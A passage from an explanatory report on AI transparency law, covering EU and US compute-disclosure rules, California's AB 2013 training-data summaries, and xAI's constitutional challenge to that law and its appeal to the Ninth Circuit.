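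xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first formal requests made clear that it expects developers to have their documentation drafted by now, whether or not they signed.

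### What US law requires

The US government briefly required companies to report on their largest training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order did not explicitly require a compute total for each model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reports.

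California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information about models above the threshold, but they don't have to say how much compute they used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses compute to define the models it covers without requiring developers to disclose the amount. At most, the public can infer that a model covered by these laws used more than 10²⁶ operations.

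The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same threshold but would also let the Department of Energy demand detailed information about training. That information could include a compute total, though the department would not have to publish it.

### Should the figures be public?

The best argument for confidentiality is that these figures reveal more together than separately. A rival that knew a model's compute and parameter count could divide compute by parameter count to estimate how much data the developer used. If it also knew the chip-days, it could estimate how efficiently the developer trains. The AI Office needs precise numbers to apply the thresholds, and companies may be more willing to provide them if competitors will not see them.

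But confidential reporting works only if regulators can check what they receive. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, but Martino Lena argues that access is only a first step, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. This is less of a problem for compute, which regulators can check against chip records.

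Supporters of open science want the figures published so that outsiders can do some of this checking. Without them, researchers cannot easily tell whether one model outperforms another because of a better training method or more compute. Nor can they measure how much energy the industry uses for training, or spot a developer that should have notified the Commission and did not. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but they cannot tell from the weights how much compute was used to train it. The Act's open-source exemption also means that many developers of these models do not have to document their compute for regulators.

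The trade-secret argument is much weaker for rough figures than for exact ones. National authorities already receive compute as an order of magnitude and parameters as a range. Publishing these figures would help researchers compare models and reveal little to rivals about how a developer trains. Training energy is riskier to publish because regulators receive it to two significant figures and a competitor could use it to estimate compute. Publishing a range instead would avoid most of that risk.

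## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge to it

California's AB 2013 covers more developers than the EU's rules but requires much less detail from them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which is three pages long, applies to anyone, including state and local government agencies, who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system for the public. It makes no exception for small firms, free services or open-weight models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a developer if the new version works materially differently. The EU's one-third compute test for modified models is much harder to meet.

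Developers had to post their documentation by 1 January 2026 and must do so again before each new release or substantial update. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including some no longer in regular use (PPC Land, 2026). Unlike the EU, California gave developers no extra time to document older models.

Three kinds of system are exempt: those whose only purpose is security, those whose only purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and those built for national security or defence and available only to federal bodies. For every other system, the summary must cover twelve topics:

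| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether it bought or licensed them; when the data were collected |
| Content | The number of data points; their types; whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; how and why it cleaned or changed them; when it first used them; whether it used synthetic data |

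This list is a minimum, because the statute says the summary is "not limited to" these topics. It also defines training to include testing and validation, so developers should describe the data they used to evaluate a system as well as the data they trained it on. The statute doesn't require them to disclose anything about compute, model size or energy.

AB 2013 contains no penalty clause, so California has to enforce it through other laws. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to use its Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

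### How the summaries compare with the EU's

As written, California's rule on naming sources is broader than the EU's because it applies to "the sources or owners of the datasets" regardless of size, while the EU template lets developers leave smaller public datasets unnamed. But California requires only a "high-level summary" and, unlike the EU, doesn't require a list of scraped domains, so a developer can try to name only a category, such as public web data.

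California's rule on dataset size is looser than the EU's, which makes every developer use the same ranges and units. In California, developers may give the number of data points in general ranges, but the statute doesn't set the ranges or define a data point. A web page of 1,000 tokens could count as one data point or as 1,000.

The copyright question is the least informative of the three. Copyright protects most writing and pictures automatically, so almost any developer that trained on web pages would have to answer yes. The EU template requires developers to explain how they respect opt-outs, and that explanation is more useful to a rights holder deciding what to do next.

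OpenAI's and xAI's filings show how little a developer may say about the sources of its training data. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary also uses broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material.

OpenAI also says in its California summary that it began collecting data around 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra says its crawled data starts from about March 2013. The dates may refer to different things, such as when an archive captured a page and when OpenAI obtained it. A standard format would prevent this confusion.

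### xAI's lawsuit and the free-speech claim

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 30 December, the company published a limited summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

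xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. California first argued that xAI had no right to sue at all. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, because xAI had complied only partly and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a company publish facts about its product therefore compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for such laws:

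| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | It must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech | It must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after another case | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures within commercial speech | It must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

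Bernal began with strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. He applied a lower level of scrutiny after deciding that the summaries were probably commercial speech. That term once referred mainly to advertising, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also applies it to disclosures that inform people about an actual or potential purchase. Bernal gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough.

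xAI also argued that California wanted to influence what its models say, and pointed to language about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reproduces much of the ruling, Bernal found that this language came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the statute regulates a model's answers.

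Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he left open whether further evidence would show that the summaries have little practical value, or that California demands more than it needs. On 4 March 2026 he ruled that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but not a likelihood, and refused the injunction.

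### Trade secrets and vagueness

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI argued that its trade secrets are property. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said it makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and restricts access to its datasets. It claimed that the law would force it to reveal the datasets' sources, sizes, types and purposes.

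Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but he found that xAI had not identified one. A company has to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows. PPC Land reports that xAI never said its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals".

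xAI could hardly describe a secret in a public filing without giving it away, but courts can accept such details under seal. The summary it published in December also weakens its claim. If that summary satisfies the law, then xAI has complied without losing any secrets. xAI's case depends on the state demanding more, and nobody has yet settled how much more the state could demand.

That uncertainty was the basis of xAI's third claim, that AB 2013 is too vague for a company to know how to comply. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", its list of topics is open-ended, and it refers to data used in "training" in some places and "development" in others. Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" comfortably throughout its own complaint, and that a list of twelve topics gives fair warning even if it is incomplete. He left the difference between training and development to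 be resolved with later evidence.

His answer is more convincing for "dataset" than for "data point", because a developer can understand both terms and still not know whether to count pages or tokens. But since the law accepts general ranges, a developer that states its unit and counts honestly has little reason to fear punishment.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the original case until it rules. In its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI said that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself had said was generally not enough. It accused him of upholding the law on speculation that the state might find a better justification later. This is one of its stronger points. Under intermediate scrutiny the state has to justify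 the law, yet Bernal counted the thin evidence against xAI.

California replied that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of a model's biases or limitations. It also said that xAI still had not named a specific secret it would have to publish. The bias argument carries some risk for the state, because xAI says the law's real target is data that California considers biased.

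In its final brief, in September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source that no rival has thought of using, but much less so for a category such as public internet data, which every large developer already uses. California has a related difficulty, because it stresses how little the summaries reveal when answering the trade-secret claim and how useful they are when answering the free-speech claim.

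Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing with 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summaries to ingredient labels on food. It argued that the court should use the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Ninth Circuit had already applied it to disclosures unrelated to deception, such as a warning about radiation from mobile phones. xAI had argued that the summaries cannot be commercial speech because it has no economic reason to publish them. The nonprofit replied that tobacco companies have no economic reason to publish health warnings either.

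The comparison with ingredient labels supports the legal argument better than it describes the filings, because OpenAI and xAI named broad categories of data instead of specific ingredients, as a food label would.

xAI relied on a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on social media. That law made companies report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, which the court saw as forcing them to express opinions on contested issues. xAI said AB 2013 does something similar where it requires developers to explain how datasets serve a system's purpose and why they cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. This is true of removing duplicate pages, but less so of filtering out hate speech or political propaganda.

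The Knight Institute, which specialises in free-speech law, also backed the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that courts should be lenient towards laws that make accurate product information available. The institute sees no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech.

AI researchers and two organisations, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, made a more technical case. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they told the court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. They said undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions. AB 2013 would help with personal information,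 but none of its twelve topics covers illegal material or overlap with test questions, so their argument would better support a more demanding law.

Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November and appears not to have done so by early December. Developers must comply with the law while the appeal is pending.

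### What a ruling would mean for other laws

On 9 November, the Ninth Circuit issued a climate-reporting decision that probably helps California. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to block a requirement that large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they are factual and matter to investors. But it found that California probably could not make companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the risk assessments required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

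Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires resemble the emissions reports that survived, because a developer states facts about data it chose and used, even if other people created it. The court also accepted that giving investors better information is a substantial interest, which makes it harder for xAI to dismiss consumers' interest as mere curiosity. The court used intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied, and the judges in xAI's case could do the same.

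A ruling for California under *Zauderer* would give other disclosure laws the most protection. If the court upheld Bernal's order under intermediate scrutiny, AB 2013 would remain in force, but companies would have a stronger basis for challenging other laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A strict scrutiny ruling would be far more disruptive. Transformer reports that legal experts fear it would threaten the safety disclosures in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the same reasoning could extend to financial and environmental disclosures. If xAI won on trade secrets or vagueness, AB 2013 could fall with less damage to other laws.

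A ruling for xAI would have a narrower immediate effect than these warnings suggest. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. xAI has challenged the law only as it applies to xAI, so an injunction would not excuse OpenAI or Google, though they could bring similar cases. Whatever the outcome of xAI's case, SB 53 and the RAISE Act may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because a company's account of how it assesses catastrophic risk is closer to the climate-risk assessments that the court rejected.

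The Supreme Court could also change the tests. Bernal relied on a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information to a state agency. The industry asked the Supreme Court to review that decision in February 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, one question in the petition is whether correcting "information asymmetries" is enough to justify a reporting requirement. xAI (2026) filed a brief urging the court to take the case.

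### Whether the summaries help anyone

Jacqui Irwin, the legislator who wrote AB 2013, wanted it to help consumers decide how much to trust an AI system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. In a paper partly from Stanford on the limits of data transparency policy, Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies behind laws of this kind: that the required information will serve lawmakers' stated goal, that developers will comply, and that disclosure will change how developers behave or what the public understands.

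AB 2013 is open to all three criticisms. A consumer choosing between two chatbots learns little if both developers say they used public, licensed and user data. The state can take developers to court, but with no standard format and no settled meaning of "high-level", it would first have to establish what counts as a sufficient summary. A developer has little reason to change its practices if its summary is much like everyone else's.

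The climate case suggests that disclosure can work when the reported figures are comparable. The Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions and energy use cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Emissions reports use a common unit, so investors can compare figures between companies and from year to year. California's summaries have no common unit, even for dataset size.

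Orr objects that a list of contents hides why developers chose them. This objection applies less to AB 2013 than to the EU template, because California requires developers to say how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. A full answer would explain choices such as why a developer preferred one kind of website or removed another. But a developer can also answer that it chose the data to make the model more capable and cleaned them to improve quality, which is true of almost any model.

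California could not easily demand much more on this point. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to make companies disclose facts rather than judgments on contested issues, because courts are more likely to uphold factual requirements. A rule requiring developers to list the filters they applied would fit that advice, but one requiring them to assess whether those filters biased the data probably would not.

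### Other proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed similar disclosure rules. The TRAIN Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training, according to PPC Land. A bipartisan House bill from 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for the data behind high-impact models, including where the data came from and whether the developer collects data from users. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, a separate bill on copyrighted training material, in February 2025. The First Amendment would apply to any of these laws, as it does to AB 2013.
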